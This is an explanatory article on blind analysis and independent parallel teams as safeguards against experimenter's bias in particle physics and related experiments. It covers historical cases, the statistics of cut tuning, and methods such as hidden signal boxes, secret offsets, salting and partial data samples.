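# Blind analysis and separate independent teams as safeguards in large research collaborations

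## Why would researchers hide their own result from themselves?

In a blind analysis, researchers cannot see their result until they have fixed the method that produces it. Particle physicists began to adopt this practice around 1990 and now use it for many of their measurements. They call revealing the result "unblinding" or "opening the box". Some large collaborations use another safeguard, in which several teams analyse the same data without contact, as the Event Horizon Telescope's teams did for the first image of a black hole. Both safeguards are meant to reduce the risk that researchers who can see a result taking shape will unknowingly steer it towards the answer they expect.

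Medicine adopted blinding first. In a good drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the placebo. Particles, unlike patients, can't respond to an experimenter's hopes, and for most of the history of their fields, nuclear and particle physicists analysed their data without blinding. But a physicist's hopes can still influence the many choices made during an analysis.

### What a particle physics analysis involves

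A particle physics experiment records events, which are single collisions or decays. About a billion collisions happen every second at the largest detectors of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's proton collider near Geneva, but the electronics can store at most a thousand of them (Junk and Lyons, 2020, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). Software then reconstructs particle tracks and energies from the stored signals.

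Most stored events are irrelevant to any given question. Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* uses the example of testing whether a B meson, a short-lived particle, decays into two lighter particles called a D meson and a pion. The analysts select events that contain a D meson and a pion, then use the energies and momenta of the pair to calculate the mass of the particle that would have produced it. Real decays, the signal, cluster near 5.28 GeV, the mass of the B meson in the units physicists use. Other processes produce such pairs by accident across a wide range of masses, and these events are the background. The narrow band around 5.28 GeV is called the signal region. The analysts use the data next to it, the sidebands, to estimate how much background the signal region contains, and they count any events there beyond that estimate as signal.

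To make the signal stand out, researchers apply cuts, which are rules that decide which events to keep. A cut might require a minimum energy or limit how badly a track fits. A tighter cut removes more background but also more signal, and someone has to choose the threshold for each cut.

Counts fluctuate by chance. When physicists expect N events, the actual number typically differs from N by about the square root of N, a distance they call one sigma. If they expect 100 background events and find 130, the excess is 3 sigma, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 740 tries. Physicists require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, which corresponds to a chance of less than one in about 3.5 million.

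All of this concerns statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic error comes from the instrument, the model or the method, and more data does not remove it. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from LEP, an earlier collider at CERN. For LEP's first five years, nobody considered that current leaking from the local electric railway might be affecting its measurements. The current was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing the magnetic field, which changed the measured mass of a particle called the Z boson. Such surprises are common enough that sigmas cannot be taken at face value. When Bailey compared pairs of published measurements of the same particle property, 2.4% of the pairs disagreed by more than 5 sigma. If the stated errors were right and followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million should disagree by that much.

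### Why a large collaboration relies on rules

ATLAS and CMS, the two collaborations that discovered the Higgs boson, each have more than 3,000 physicists, and no member can check everything behind a result. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) treats this as normal in team research, where members usually lack the expertise to evaluate every step and have to trust one another. In 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig drew a stronger conclusion from a measurement of the lifetime of charm particles. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), he argued that the team as a whole had enough evidence for the result, though perhaps no single member did.

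Outsiders are in no better position to check a result, because the collaborations have long controlled access to their data. Within a collaboration, several groups cross-check each result with their own algorithms, according to *Unveiling Hidden Physics at the LHC* (2021). Physicists have argued against releasing data to the public because this quality control would be lost.

Trusting a colleague's competence and honesty does not protect against a bias that the colleague is unaware of. A procedural rule can help, because a physicist who could never redo a detector's calibration can still check whether the analysts settled their cuts before they looked at the signal region. Such rules take away some freedom. Nautilus' *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* describes limits on how far an individual physicist in ATLAS can propose a new cut.

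### How expectations get into a result

Experimenter's bias is a shift in a result caused by what the analysts expect or want to find. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, restricts the term to unintended influence, which excludes fraud. Physicists handle most other biases by estimating their size and including it in the systematic error. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, point out that this does not work for experimenter's bias, because nobody can estimate an influence they are not aware of. The only option is to prevent it. Klein and Roodman describe three ways the bias can enter an analysis.

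One source of bias is the choice of a cut. The sensitivity of an analysis often barely changes over a wide range of cut values, so any value in the range is defensible. But each value lets in a slightly different set of events, which changes the result by about as much as its statistical error. Analysts who can see the result while they choose can therefore push it in one direction, even if every choice they make is defensible.

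Klein and Roodman show how quickly small pushes add up. Take a search that starts with N events in the signal region, all of them background, and applies a series of cuts. Write A for the fraction of events that a cut should keep and A′ for the fraction it does keep after biased tuning. The apparent signal, in sigmas, is

S = (product of all A′/A − 1) × √(N × product of all A).

Now let N be 2,500, with ten cuts that should each keep 90% of the events. Together they should keep 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 of the events, or about 872. One sigma is the square root of 872, or 29.5 events. If tuning makes each cut keep 1% more than it should, the surplus after ten cuts is 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or 10.5%. That is about 91 extra events, which give the analysts a false signal of a particle at 3.1 sigma (91 / 29.5).

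Klein and Roodman add that a bias of 1% per cut is not so easy to reach. The first cut should keep 2,250 events, and chance moves that number by only about 15, or 0.7%. To reach 1%, the analysts would have to make an effort or start from a lucky fluctuation. A simulation in Oser's *Blind Analyses* (2010) gives a better idea of the effect of ordinary tuning. His imaginary student also has about 2,500 events and ten cuts. The student's computer model puts the best value of each cut near 0.90 but is not precise enough to distinguish 0.88 from 0.92, so he picks whichever value in that range makes the signal look largest. In 1,000 simulated data sets that contained only background, the average false signal was 1.1 sigma. A false signal of 3 sigma was still unusual, but tuning made it about twenty times more likely, raising its chance from 0.2% to 4.5%.

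Bias can also enter when analysts accept or reject single events. This matters most in searches for very rare processes, where two or three events can decide the result. Nearly every event looks odd in some way when examined closely, so analysts who check events one at a time can find a reason to drop an unwelcome one. Dropping events makes the upper limit on the process stricter than is justified, while choosing a cut to keep them can create a false signal. Klein and Roodman think this is perhaps the most dangerous form of bias. Oser describes a case from the 1960s in which physicists rejected whole data-taking runs in this way. They reported, with high significance, that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 meson was split in two, and theorists began trying to explain the split. The detector was so complex that the experimenters could find some fault with any run, and in practice they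 discarded the runs that did not show a split.

The remaining route is stopping bias, in which researchers search for mistakes only until the result looks right. Klein and Roodman consider it probably the most common. Barlow describes the usual sequence. The physicist compares a new result with accepted theory, finds a disagreement, and looks for a bug. The physicist probably finds one, since complicated analyses have bugs, and keeps searching until the agreement is acceptable. Each correction may be sound, but the result can still be biased by the bugs that nobody looked for because the answer already seemed right.

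Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas seem to have let the value they expected influence their result in 1915. They measured the ratio of magnetism to rotation in iron, for which their theory predicted a value of 1, and obtained 1.02 ± 0.10. The right value is about 2. Oser thinks they knew of the experiment's many difficulties, such as stray magnetic fields, and believed they had them under control once the number agreed with the theory. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that an American physicist named Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

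Researchers who can see their results as they work tend to check the expected ones less than the surprising ones. Klein and Roodman grant that there is a case for working this way, because a result that contradicts everything known probably does contain a mistake and deserves more checking. But Roodman argues that agreement with earlier work gives no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct. Physicists can learn that from other tests, such as whether the result stays stable across subsets of the data, and they can run many of these tests without seeing the final number.

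### Dunnington's angle

Frank Dunnington worked this way long before the practice was common. In a paper that Klein and Roodman date to 1932, he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, for which earlier experiments had given widely differing values. His formula included the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be around 340 degrees. Dunnington asked his machinist to build the apparatus close to that angle, but not exactly at it, and not to tell him the true figure. He could then study every correction and source of error, since none depended on the exact angle, but he could not calculate the final value. He measured the angle and put it into the formula only when he was ready to publish. Kinsler (1934) gives the result as 1.7571 ± 0.0015, in units of ten million electromagnetic units per gram.

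At the end of his paper, Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by seeking out corrections that move the result in the desired direction.

### What old measurements show

If physicists do work toward expected values, new measurements should be too close to the older ones and too far from the value that better instruments later established.

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic case in which researchers are suspected of favoring the result they expected. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) covers the history in detail. In 1935 a large experiment in California, begun by Albert Michelson, gave 299,774 ± 6 km/s. Over the next six years, experiments of a different design gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the physical constants, settled on 299,776 ± 4. The true value is about 17 km/s higher,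 four times Birge's error. During the Second World War, engineers who guided British bombers by radio signals found that their distances were more accurate if they assumed a higher speed of light. By 1949 the American surveyor Carl Aslakson had derived 299,792.4 km/s from radar distances that he could check against ground surveys.

Eight results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed with one another twice as closely as their stated errors implied they should, and all were wrong in the same direction. Looking back in 1957, Birge explained that an investigator hunts for errors until the result comes close to the accepted value, and "then he stops!" Isaac adds that Birge himself contributed to the problem. He had already proposed 299,776 in 1934, and he got the small error on the California result by excluding observations he judged to be bad. With all the observations included,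 the error is 13.3, and the modern value is only about 1.3 standard deviations away. The discrepancy was therefore shocking partly because the error bar was too small, but that does not explain why the other experiments clustered where they did.

The Particle Data Group compiles and averages measurements of particle properties, and its *Reviews, Tables & Plots* (2026) still includes plots of how these values have changed over the years. Some values drift or jump. In its 1980 edition, which Jeng quotes, the group warned of a "psychological danger in preparing tables of 'right' answers". But the plots are weak evidence of bias, because each average contains most of the data behind the previous one, so successive points are bound to be similar.

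Klein and Roodman therefore re-examined individual measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron and the mass of the Lambda particle. They asked whether each measurement was closer to the average at the time or to the modern value. To compare these two reference values, they calculated chi-squared for each one by dividing every measurement's distance from it by the measurement's stated error, squaring the results, and adding them up. If the stated errors and the reference value are right, the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements.

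| Reference value | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Average published before each measurement | 131.2 | 83 |
| Modern average | 249.7 | about 82 |

The measurements fit the old averages much better than the modern ones, but they fit neither very well. For 83 degrees of freedom, a chi-squared total above about 110 is unusual, so the stated errors were probably too small, whatever the reason for the better fit to the old averages. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and admit that their selection of the four quantities is itself biased.

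They also allow innocent explanations. Experiments of the same period often share a technique, and if the technique has an undiscovered flaw, all of their results will be off by a similar amount. The experiments may also all lack a physical correction that theorists worked out only later. Either problem would make results from the same period cluster together, even if nobody's expectations influenced them. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the shifts in published values of Hubble's constant, the rate at which the universe expands, largely to astronomers' discovery of systematic errors but also to peer pressure.

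Bailey's study covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. In physics, two measurements of the same quantity are more likely to agree if they were published close together in time, but he found no such pattern in medical research. Bailey concludes that either expectations or shared methods must be responsible for the pattern in physics, but his data cannot separate the two.

Results that agree too well are another hint of bias. Roodman cites 14 measurements of the ratio of two B meson lifetimes, with a chi-squared of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. Agreement that close should happen 1.5% of the time. A few such cases will turn up by luck among the hundreds of averages in the Particle Data Group's tables, and Roodman draws no conclusion against any single experiment. Jeng reports a case that is harder to attribute to luck. In the 1980s, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined old measurements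 of physical constants and found that experimenters had nearly always understated their errors. The one exception was a comparison of two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, where everybody knew the answer ought to be 1. The odds against those results clustering so tightly around 1 were 200 to 1.

Klein and Roodman argue that the mere possibility of bias is reason enough to hide the result, and they do not claim to have proved that bias has distorted measurements in their field. Experiments have become so large and expensive that years may pass before anyone repeats one. In the meantime, a biased result can mislead theorists or persuade a funding agency to pay for another experiment to follow it up.

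## How can a team finish an analysis without seeing the answer?

Physicists can't calibrate a detector or spot a faulty run without looking at data, so they can't hide all of it. Klein and Roodman advise hiding as little as possible, ideally only the events or the single number that would reveal the result. What to hide depends on the measurement. A search for a very rare decay may depend on two or three events in a known place, while a precision measurement may use millions of events, none of which matters much by itself.

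### Hiding the signal region

Physicists on E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, seem to have been the first to use a hidden signal box. They were searching for a decay in which a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon turns into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, forbids this decay, so even a few real examples would have been a major discovery.

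For each candidate event, the physicists calculated the mass of the particle that would have produced the muon and the electron. They also calculated the pair's combined momentum at right angles to the kaon beam, which should be close to zero if nothing else came out of the decay. On a plot of these two quantities, signal events would cluster at the kaon's mass and near zero sideways momentum. The physicists drew a box around that area and hid the events inside it.

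Most of the background came from an ordinary decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino. The pion can turn into a muon in flight, and the neutrino escapes with some of the energy, so the calculated mass usually comes out too low. The E791 team tuned its cuts on a sideband of events with too much sideways momentum to fall in the box. When the cuts were final, the team opened the box and found it empty. *Improved upper limit on the branching ratio* (1993) reports, at 90% confidence, that fewer than 3.9 in 100 billion of these kaons decay into a muon and an electron.

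In *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*, Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues describe how E791's successor, E871, hid events with masses from 490 to 505 MeV (1,000 MeV is 1 GeV). This range extended about five times the detector's resolution on either side of the kaon's mass. The signal region they eventually chose was less than half as wide, and its limit on the square of the sideways momentum was one-fifth as high. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding a box larger than the signal region because analysts can shrink it later but cannot enlarge it once they have seen the events just outside. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, adds that the detector's imperfect resolution could spread real signal events beyond the edges of a tight box, where the analysts would see them.

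The E871 team then had to predict how much background the box contained. A correctly measured pion decay cannot produce a mass above 489.3 MeV, just below the box, so these decays enter the box only when something goes wrong, for example when the electron scatters off material at the start of the detector. The team simulated such events, compared the simulation with real events outside the box, and predicted about one background event in a suitable signal region. That was too many for a search in which a few events would count as a discovery. The team added cuts against scattered electrons and adjusted the whole selection until the predicted background from this source was 0.1 event. Reducing it by another factor of ten would have removed half the signal.

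They then ran the finished analysis on all the data, including the box, for the first time. They found no events in the signal region. If the decay would produce μ detectable events on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which is 10% when μ is 2.3. An empty signal region therefore rules out averages above 2.3 with 90% confidence. Dividing 2.3 by the number of kaon decays that the detector could have caught gave an upper limit of 4.7 in a trillion on the decay's probability.

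By the same arithmetic, the 2.3 would become 3.9 with one event in the region and no background. An analyst who dropped that event would make the limit about 40% stricter.

A search can produce a clear result even when there are events in the box. Komatsubara's *Kaon Rare Decays* describes a search at Fermilab for another rare kaon decay. The physicists found two events in the signal region, where they had already predicted 1.06 from background. A background of that size produces two or more events about 29% of the time, so they reported a limit rather than a discovery.

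Klein and Roodman set two conditions for this method. Analysts must know where the signal would appear and be able to predict the background without using any event in the box. Harrison notes that sidebands are reliable only if the measured quantities are unrelated. For instance, if events with high sideways momentum also tend to have unusual masses, those events misrepresent the background at low sideways momentum. Analysts can use simulated events to check whether the quantities are related.

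Some teams also test their background estimate on real data before they look at the result. At CERN, the NA48/1 physicists hid a signal region and a larger control region around it, according to *Latest Results from NA48 and NA48/1*. After fixing their cuts and estimating the background, they opened the control region first. They could still change the cuts before opening the signal region.

At BaBar, an experiment on B mesons at Stanford, analysts needed permission to open the box. According to Harrison, they had to show a working group of colleagues how they had chosen the cuts, the background they expected, the fraction of real decays that would survive, the sensitivity of the search, and the size of the systematic errors. For a high-profile result, colleagues might gather around a public terminal for an "unblinding party" and watch someone run the last piece of code.

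### The Higgs search in 2012

Hiding the signal region was harder in the search for the Higgs boson because theory did not predict the particle's mass. Earlier experiments had ruled out most of the possible values, and by early 2012 both ATLAS and CMS had seen a small excess near 125 GeV in their 2011 data. The excess was about 3 sigma at that mass alone, but only about 2 sigma after allowing for all the other masses where chance could have produced one. When the collider then began to supply new data at a higher energy, everybody already knew to look near 125 GeV.

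The CMS Collaboration's *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012) reports that the collaboration formally approved and fixed its selection procedures before anyone examined the signal region. Its earlier Higgs searches had followed similar but less formal rules. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance* (2015), describes how this worked in the search for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. The group hid every photon pair with a mass between 110 and 150 GeV while it developed the analysis using simulated events and real events outside that range.

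A week before it looked at the signal region, the group showed the collaboration how large an excess to expect if the Higgs boson existed, and received preliminary approval. On 14 June 2012, after a further review, it got permission to open the simpler of its analyses. The main analysis, which used machine learning to sort events, had to wait for a new set of simulated events. That night, two teams with separate software compared their expected results and the number of events they had selected. When these agreed, at about 3 a.m. on 15 June, both teams looked at the signal region. Both saw an excess around 125 GeV, about where the 2011 excess had been.

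Yang presented the result to CMS physicists that afternoon. The combined excess in the 2011 and 2012 data was about 4 sigma. But only the 2012 data provided a fresh test, because the physicists had known about the 2011 excess for months.

ATLAS blinded its Higgs search differently for different decays, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson* (2012). For decays into two photons or four leptons (electrons or muons), the physicists tuned their analyses on simulated events and stopped changing the analyses before looking at the 2012 data. Decays into two W bosons produce neutrinos, which escape, so the signal has no sharp peak and the result depends heavily on the background prediction. For these decays, ATLAS hid the region where a Higgs boson of 110 to 140 GeV would appear, and looked at it only after the predictions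 matched the data in control samples, which were mostly background.

Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, calls this a classic case of blinding but thinks physicists could easily have found the Higgs boson without it once they had enough data. That is probably right, since a real peak keeps growing as data accumulate. The blinding was more useful in June, when the physicists had to decide how much to trust an excess in a modest amount of new data, at exactly the mass where they hoped to find one.

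### Hiding a number

A box would not have worked for KTeV, a Fermilab experiment, because the physicists needed millions of kaon decays and had to study them closely to understand the detector. KTeV measured ε′/ε (epsilon-prime over epsilon), which describes a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in how neutral kaons decay. The physicists compared the rates at which long-lived and short-lived kaons decay into charged pions with the rates at which they decay into neutral pions.

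They also had several values to drift towards. In units of one ten-thousandth, theorists' estimates ran from a few to about 15, and the two best earlier measurements disagreed with each other by about 2.5 sigma. The KTeV physicists therefore changed their fitting program so that it displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C.

Here "true value" means the number the fit actually produced. The computer picked the sign and the constant C at random and kept both hidden. It drew C from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 units, much wider than the range of plausible answers.

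Suppose the fit gives 20 units, the secret sign is −1 and C is −47. The program displays −67. If the analysts then correct a detector effect and the fit rises to 23, the display changes to −70. They can see that the correction shifts the result by 3 units, but the secret sign hides whether the result went up or down. If the program only added C, the value would still be hidden, but the analysts could see whether each correction raised or lowered it. A physicist who hoped for a large value could then be quicker to accept the corrections that raised it.

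In practice, KTeV had to reveal the sign early, because the physicists could not fully evaluate their systematic errors without it. They kept C secret until a week before they announced the result, and Harrison reports that they made no changes to the analysis during that week. They had also run two analyses in parallel with different secret numbers, so neither group could steer towards the other's answer. Once both analyses were complete, the groups switched to the same secret numbers so that they could check whether their results agreed without knowing what the result was.

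*Observation of Direct CP Violation* reported an answer of 28.0 units with a total error of about 4.1, well above most theorists' estimates. Ten years later, *The Final Measurement of Epsilon'/Epsilon from KTeV* (2009) replaced it with 19.2 ± 2.1, based on the full data set and an improved analysis. The hidden offset could keep the physicists' expectations from influencing the first value, but it did not protect against chance or systematic error.

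This method works when the result is one number that analysts can separate from everything else they need to study. In a small experiment, they may be able to hide a property of the apparatus, as Dunnington did with his angle. Klein and Roodman describe a test of Newton's law of gravity at the University of California, Irvine, in which physicists measured the pull of several masses on a delicate balance. They wanted to detect deviations as small as one part in 10,000, but they knew one of the masses only to within 1% because someone outside the group kept the exact figure from them until they had finished. Larger experiments can rarely do this because they need precise detector settings for calibration. In Brookhaven's measurement of the muon's magnetism, however, two groups each hid one of the two frequencies needed for the answer.

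### Disguising a plot

Sometimes hiding the number is not enough, because a plot can reveal it. BaBar had this problem when it measured sin2β, which describes a difference between B mesons and their antiparticles. The collider produced B mesons in pairs. When one decayed in the way under study, the physicists used its partner to determine whether it had been a B or an anti-B. They then plotted the time between the two decays, which is negative if the meson under study decayed first.

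The B and anti-B curves lean in opposite directions, one towards positive times and the other towards negative times. They would look the same if sin2β were zero, and anyone who sees them side by side can estimate sin2β by eye. Other measurements suggested a value around 0.7, so the physicists knew what shape to expect. But they had to look at the decay times to check that their fit described the data.

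They solved this by plotting a disguised time:

hidden time = (+1 or −1) × tag × true time + offset.

The tag is +1 for a B and −1 for an anti-B. Multiplying by it flips the anti-B curve left to right. The two curves are nearly mirror images, so they then almost overlap, which removes the visible difference between them. Both still lean to the same side of zero, so the secret offset shifts them by an unknown amount to hide where zero is. The random sign hides which way they lean.

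The physicists used the real times in the fit and the disguised times only in the plots. They also banned the ordinary check of drawing the fitted curve over the data. The data points were too scattered to show exactly where the peak was, but a smooth curve would have shown it. Instead, they plotted the differences between the data and the curve. By BaBar's third public result, they had found they could drop the disguise and plot B and anti-B mesons together, because the asymmetry cancels out in the sum.

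### Adding and removing events

An offset can't easily disguise a result that comes from counting events, because the analysts can see how many there are. They could hide the signal region, but then they couldn't study the signal. Klein and Roodman illustrate this danger with a story from the physicist Burton Richter, who was looking for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had found that it happened less than once in a million decays, so he concentrated on reducing the background. Then he heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay at a rate of about one in 10,000. When he looked in his own experiment, he found the signal, which he could have seen on the first day.

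Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), in a Canadian nickel mine, found a way to study all aspects of their signal without knowing its size. They were measuring how many neutrinos arrive from the Sun. Some neutrinos split a nucleus in the detector's thousand tonnes of heavy water and release a neutron, so the physicists could count neutrons to work out the number of neutrinos. They had already published one result. For the next phase they dissolved two tonnes of salt in the water to catch more neutrons, and they wanted the new count to be independent of the old one.

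The SNO team first added an unknown number of extra neutrons to the data. Muons from cosmic rays also release neutrons in the detector, and the analysis normally discards everything in the 20 seconds after a muon passes. The team secretly left a short gap in this rule, so the data kept some of these neutrons, which were nearly identical to the ones released by solar neutrinos. It used real neutrons because simulated events might have differed from real ones in ways the analysts would notice.

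If SNO had only added events, the analysts would still have known that the true number could not be higher than the number they saw. If that number already seemed too low, they might have looked harder for lost neutrons than for extra background. SNO therefore also removed an unknown fraction of all the events. Klein and Roodman put that fraction at 20 to 40%, while SNO's own paper, *Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux* by Ahmed, Anthony and colleagues, gives less than 30%.

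In a made-up example, if there are 1,300 real neutrons and the team adds 400 and then removes a quarter of the total, the analysts see 1,275. If there are 1,000 real neutrons and the team adds 600 and removes a fifth of the total, they see 1,280. The analysts can't tell the two cases apart, though the true numbers differ by 30%. SNO also multiplied the assumed probability of the neutrino reaction by a secret factor, so even the correct number of neutrons would have given a wrong number of neutrinos.

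The physicists finalised their method, then restored the data and ran the analysis again. They found 5.21 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, or 4.90 million if they assumed the expected spread of neutrino energies. The earlier result was 5.09 million, and all three figures agree within their errors.

Dark matter searches now use a version of this method called salting. Physicists used LUX, a detector a mile underground in South Dakota, to look for WIMPs, which are hypothetical dark matter particles. They did not use a hidden box because, as Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* explains, it could have concealed rare background events they needed to understand. Instead, colleagues outside the analysis mixed fake WIMP events into the data and revealed them at the end. LIGO's physicists tested their search for gravitational waves with a similar technique. LUX's successor,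 LUX-ZEPLIN, still uses salting. Its analysts searched 280 days of data without knowing which candidate events were fake, and in 2025 they published the result, which showed no sign of WIMPs.

SNO's extra neutrons disguised a large total, whereas salting casts doubt on individual events. Even a handful of events would be exciting in a WIMP search, but any of them could be fake. Analysts therefore have less reason to protect a promising event or explain it away.

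### Developing the analysis on part of the data

A team can also choose a small part of the data at random, develop the whole analysis on it, and then run the finished analysis on the rest. SNO did this in its last phase, alongside its other methods. *Measurement of the Solar Neutrino Flux with an Array of Neutron Detectors* (Jamieson, 2008) reports that analysts could tune their cuts on one month of open data. In an early search, LIGO used 10% of its data this way and left that part out of the final result. MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, opened only 0.5% and also hid a signal box.

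Hiding part of the data prevents analysts from tuning their cuts to chance fluctuations. Suppose they notice that a tighter cut makes a bump in the open data larger. If that is only luck, the cut won't tend to favour events at the same mass in the hidden data, so the bump won't grow there.

Some of the false signal survives if the team includes the open data in the final result. Suppose the open part is a fraction f of all the data, and tuning has produced a false excess of z sigma in it. One sigma is proportional to the square root of the number of events, so the same extra events amount to z × √f sigma in the full data set. A false 3-sigma excess therefore shrinks as follows:

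| Open part of the data | False excess left in the full data |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 sigma |
| 10% | 0.9 sigma |
| 30% | 1.6 sigma |

Klein and Roodman recommend leaving the open data out of the final result if they make up more than about 30%.

A partial sample does not stop other forms of experimenter's bias, because the analysts can still calculate a rough answer from the open data. If they are measuring a particle's mass and the open data give a value that looks too low, stopping bias might lead them to a new energy calibration. That calibration applies to every event, so it shifts the hidden data by the same amount. Using a small sample only makes the value influencing them less precise. With 10% of the data, its statistical error is about three times as large as in the final result.

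The open sample also has to be large enough to reveal the background. If analysts find no background events in 10% of the data, they can rule out an average of more than 2.3 events there, by the same calculation as for an empty box. But that still allows an average of about 23 in the full data set. The sample must also represent the rest of the data, so if conditions changed from week to week, it has to include data from every period.

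Brookhaven physicists combined a partial sample with a hidden box in their search for the decay of a charged kaon into a pion and two neutrinos. According to *Measurement of the K+→π+νν̄ Branching Ratio* (2007), they chose their cuts using one third of the background data and estimated the background from the other two thirds. If they had used the same events for both, they would have chosen cuts that happened to remove those particular events, and the estimate would have been too low.

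### When nobody knows where to look

Physicists searching for an unknown particle often look for a peak anywhere in a wide range of masses, so they have no obvious place to put a box. Roodman thinks these searches may be the most vulnerable to experimenter's bias. Harrison describes a case from 1984, when the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle with a mass of about 8.3 GeV. Its physicists had chosen their cuts while looking at the data, including odd limits on the number of particles in an event and an extra set of "tuning" cuts. The peak disappeared when the cut on the angle between a photon and its neighbours was removed. The collaboration later did a blind analysis of a second batch of data and did not find the particle.

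Even in such a search, the team can hide the whole mass plot while it chooses the cuts, as long as it can estimate the background another way. It can also develop the search on part of the data. Before it looks at the plot, it can write down which masses it will test and what shape it will assume for the background. It then knows how many chances it has to find a bump and can allow for them when it calculates the significance.

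Chekanov argues that hiding data achieves little in the largest of these searches, because the team has to examine the real data closely anyway. Many of these searches look for bumps in the masses of pairs of jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists can predict the background only to within a few percent, while the data are more than ten times as precise. In a mass range with a million events, for example, random variation is about 1,000 events, but a 3% error in the prediction is 30,000. A real signal of 5,000 events would be 5 sigma if random variation were the only uncertainty, but it would be too small to distinguish from an error in the prediction.

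Chekanov proposes taking away the searchers' choices instead. They would use standard definitions of jets, electrons and photons, set by groups not directly involved in the search, and add no complex cuts of their own. Then they would look at the data directly and test any bump thoroughly. Chekanov concedes that one could call this no blinding at all, but it addresses the bias from choosing cuts and suits simple searches in which physicists have few choices to make.

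Chekanov also makes a weaker, historical argument. Physicists found the gluon, the W boson and the top quark without hiding their data, and in recent decades no traditional blind analysis has led to an unexpected discovery beyond the Standard Model. But there may have been no such discovery within reach. Chekanov acknowledges that it is hard to say how many false discoveries blinding has prevented.

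In some recent searches, physicists have let a machine-learning program pick out unusual events. One common type, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct events. Most of its training events are ordinary, so it tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly, and the physicists keep the events with the largest errors. Another type learns to distinguish events in one mass window from those in the neighbouring windows, in case the window contains something new.

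These programs can fit chance fluctuations far more effectively than a student with ten cuts. If a program selects events from the same data it was trained on, it may pick out whatever features the background in that window happened to have, and create a bump where there is no real signal. Physicists therefore train it on one part of the data and use it to select events from another. They can also keep the mass plot of the selected events hidden until they have fixed the program's inputs, its training and the threshold for calling an event unusual. While the plot is hidden, they can run the program on simulated background to check that it does not create a peak by selecting events at certain masses more often than at others.

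ATLAS published a search of this kind in 2024. The physicists trained an autoencoder on a random 1% of their events, used it to select unusual events from the full data set, and looked for bumps in nine kinds of mass plot. They found no significant excess. Because the training sample was so small, even a 3-sigma fluctuation that the autoencoder had learned would have added only about 0.3 sigma to the final result.

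Training on separate data does not help once people start looking through the selected events. Klein and Roodman warn that once physicists in a search have noticed a few strange events by eye, they find it hard to design a new analysis without making sure it keeps those events.

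## What should a team do if the result looks wrong once it is revealed?

If the analysts find a mistake after they have seen the result, they already know which way the correction will move it, and the bias that blinding kept out can return. Much therefore depends on what the team checks before it looks and what it has agreed to do if it finds a mistake later.

### The review before unblinding

Klein and Roodman suggest that in a large collaboration, the analysts should not decide alone when to unblind. Such collaborations already review their papers before publication, and a blind analysis lets colleagues do part of this review before anyone knows whether the result will be welcome. BaBar and CMS conducted their reviews this way, as described above.

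Reviewers can also check whether the data make sense at all, often without seeing the answer. The Dark Energy Survey studies how matter clumps together in the universe. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the positions of 9 million galaxies with the shapes of 140 million others. The gravity of foreground matter slightly distorts those shapes. The team used some of these measurements to predict others, then calculated how surprising the real values were. A very surprising value would mean the measurements disagreed or the model was wrong, but it would not show how clumpy the universe is. The team ran checks of this kind before unblinding.

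Some teams cannot wait for a full review. LIGO's physicists need about ten days of data to estimate the background well enough for a 5-sigma claim, but they want telescopes to start looking for a matching flash of light within about 100 seconds. They therefore have to look at a candidate before they finish checking the detectors. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, concedes that a purist would not call this a true blind analysis.

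Klein and Roodman also advise teams to plan for problems. If a team opens its signal region and finds obvious background events that a forgotten cut would have removed, it can keep the events, count them as background and accept a weaker limit. Or it can add the missing cut, as long as it works out how the late change affects the statistics. Ideally, the team chooses between these options before it opens the region.

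A harder case is an excess of events that look nothing like the expected signal. Klein and Roodman would let the team interpret them as background, but not adjust the cuts to remove or keep particular events. They warn that it is very difficult to judge a single event fairly once the result is revealed. Some experiments avoid the problem with a fit that accounts for how closely each event resembles signal or background.

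### The strict rule and the lenient rule

Under the strict rule, a team publishes whatever its fixed method gives, even if it has since found a mistake, while the lenient rule requires it to correct the mistake and report every change made after unblinding. Klein and Roodman take the lenient view: "There is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong". Blinding protects only against experimenter's bias, so a blind result can still be wrong because of a bug.

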